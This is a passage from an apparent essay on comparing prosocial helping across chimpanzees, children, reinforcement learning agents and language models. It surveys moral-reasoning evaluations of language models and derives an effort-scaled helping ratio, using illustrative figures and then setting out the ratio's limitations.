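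A model can also have a good moral reason for acting that isn't concern for the recipient. *Position* (2026) distinguishes models that reflect human moral priorities from models that can reason from norms. A model that divides money equally on principle may be reasoning well from a norm without responding to what the recipient gets.

All but one of the 69 papers in the survey tested models' verdicts, and 33 asked for justifications. Almost all gave the model a scenario that already highlighted the morally relevant facts, and Snoswell and colleagues found only one that made the model pick those facts out of raw information. The toddlers who fetched a stranger's marker had to notice for themselves that he couldn't reach it, whereas a language model in a dictator game is told that another player exists and will receive whatever the model gives.

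*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) found that models generally did better than lay people on standard moral cases, but that several did worse than people when the relevant facts were mixed in with irrelevant ones. A model's gifts in a dictator game may therefore overstate how often it would help when nobody had pointed out the need.

A model may also recognise a need without acting on it. Snoswell and colleagues say that a model's understanding of moral concepts does not predict whether it behaves accordingly. Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that an AI system can operate safely in open-ended environments only if it can understand moral reasons and constrain its behaviour to fit them. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model will help therefore has good reason to test its choices as well as its explanations.

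*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) says that if moral competence requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, current language models do not have it. This may well be true if concern means a feeling. If concern means only that a model's choices depend on what happens to others, researchers have to test for it, and the results may differ between models.

### Subtracting a control

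Researchers comparing different kinds of actor can at least use the difference between test and control, as in the chimpanzee experiments, instead of the raw rate. This difference can still mislead when the actors start from different rates. Suppose an actor chooses the prosocial option with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), where x measures how strongly it leans towards that option. If a partner adds 1 to x, an actor that starts at x = 0 goes from 50% to 73%, while one that starts at x = 2 goes only from 88% to 95%. The partner influences both equally, but the first increase is about three times as large. Comparing changes in x would correct this, provided both actors' choices follow the same rule.

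Making sure that the control removes the same thing from each actor is harder. An empty enclosure also deprives an ape of company, and a partner's absence is unfamiliar to the tall agent. Telling a language model that nobody can use the money removes the benefit to the recipient, but probably also changes which answer the model treats as expected. None of these controls adjusts for how much the actor wants its own payoff.

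### Scaling help by the actor's own motivation

To adjust for that, experimenters could measure how hard an actor works to help and divide by how hard it works for its own reward. They would need three measurements on the same task, each of them the most effort the actor will make:

- S, when it gets one unit of reward for itself
- H, when its partner gets that unit
- N, when nobody gets anything

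N captures effort from habit, or because the actor enjoys the task. If each unit of effort costs the actor k, and this other motivation has strength h, the actor stops when the cost equals the combined strength of its reasons to continue. So kS = m + h, kH = a + h and kN = h, which gives

$$\frac{H - N}{S - N} = \frac{a}{m} = w$$

The effort term k cancels out, so it doesn't matter that one actor pulls handles and another walks.

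| Actor and unit of effort | For itself (S) | For its partner (H) | For nobody (N) | Scaled helping, (H − N)/(S − N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee, pulls on a handle | 46 | 10 | 6 | 4/40 = 0.10 |
| Child, metres walked | 33 | 18 | 3 | 15/30 = 0.50 |
| Reinforcement learning agent, cells of desert crossed | 22 | 12 | 2 | 10/20 = 0.50 |
| Language model, sums solved | 12 | 30 | 8 | 22/4 = 5.50 |

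Ten pulls and 18 metres are in different units, but the scaled figures seem comparable. They suggest that the child values its partner's reward half as much as its own, and that the chimpanzee values its partner's reward a tenth as much as its own.

Suppose the experimenters test the same chimpanzee after breakfast. It makes only 14 pulls for its own food, and its other two figures stay the same. Its scaled helping rises to 4/8, or 0.50, which matches the child's, even though the chimpanzee cares no more about its partner. Testing it at several levels of hunger would reveal the problem but not solve it. The experimenters would still have to decide which level to compare with the child, and they have no independent way to tell when an ape wants apple as much as a child wants a sticker.

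The language model's 5.50 is large mainly because the model will do little more for its own reward than for nothing, so it is weak evidence that the model cares far more about its partner than about itself. If S were 10 instead of 12, the figure would double to 11, and if S were 8, it would be undefined. It is also unclear whether solving sums is a burden to the model. If the model works for a partner because it treats helping as the expected answer, subtracting N will not remove that motive, since helping is not expected when nobody can benefit.

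The reinforcement learning agent has the same figure as the child, but its programmers could have produced almost any figure by changing its reward function. If the social term in that function were the tall agent's penalty for being ahead, the figure would also fall to zero whenever the partner had more fruit.

The formula also assumes that each unit of effort is as burdensome as the last. If the child gets tired and the burden rises with the square of the distance, the correct calculation is (18² − 3²)/(33² − 3²), or about 0.29. The artificial agent doesn't get tired and may lose the same amount of eating time for each cell it crosses. If so, its figure stays at 0.50 and the two are no longer equal.

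Experimenters can leave out S by comparing how hard the same actor works for different partners. Suppose the child walks 18 metres for a partner with no stickers but only 9 for one who has plenty. Subtracting the 3 metres it walks for nobody leaves 15 and 6, so if each metre takes the same effort, the child cares 2.5 times as much about a sticker for the partner who has none. Researchers could then test whether chimpanzees and artificial agents also do more for a partner in need, without having to equate one actor's appetite with another's. With a language model, they would still need to find out whether it was responding to the partner's need or to the common opinion that needy people deserve more.
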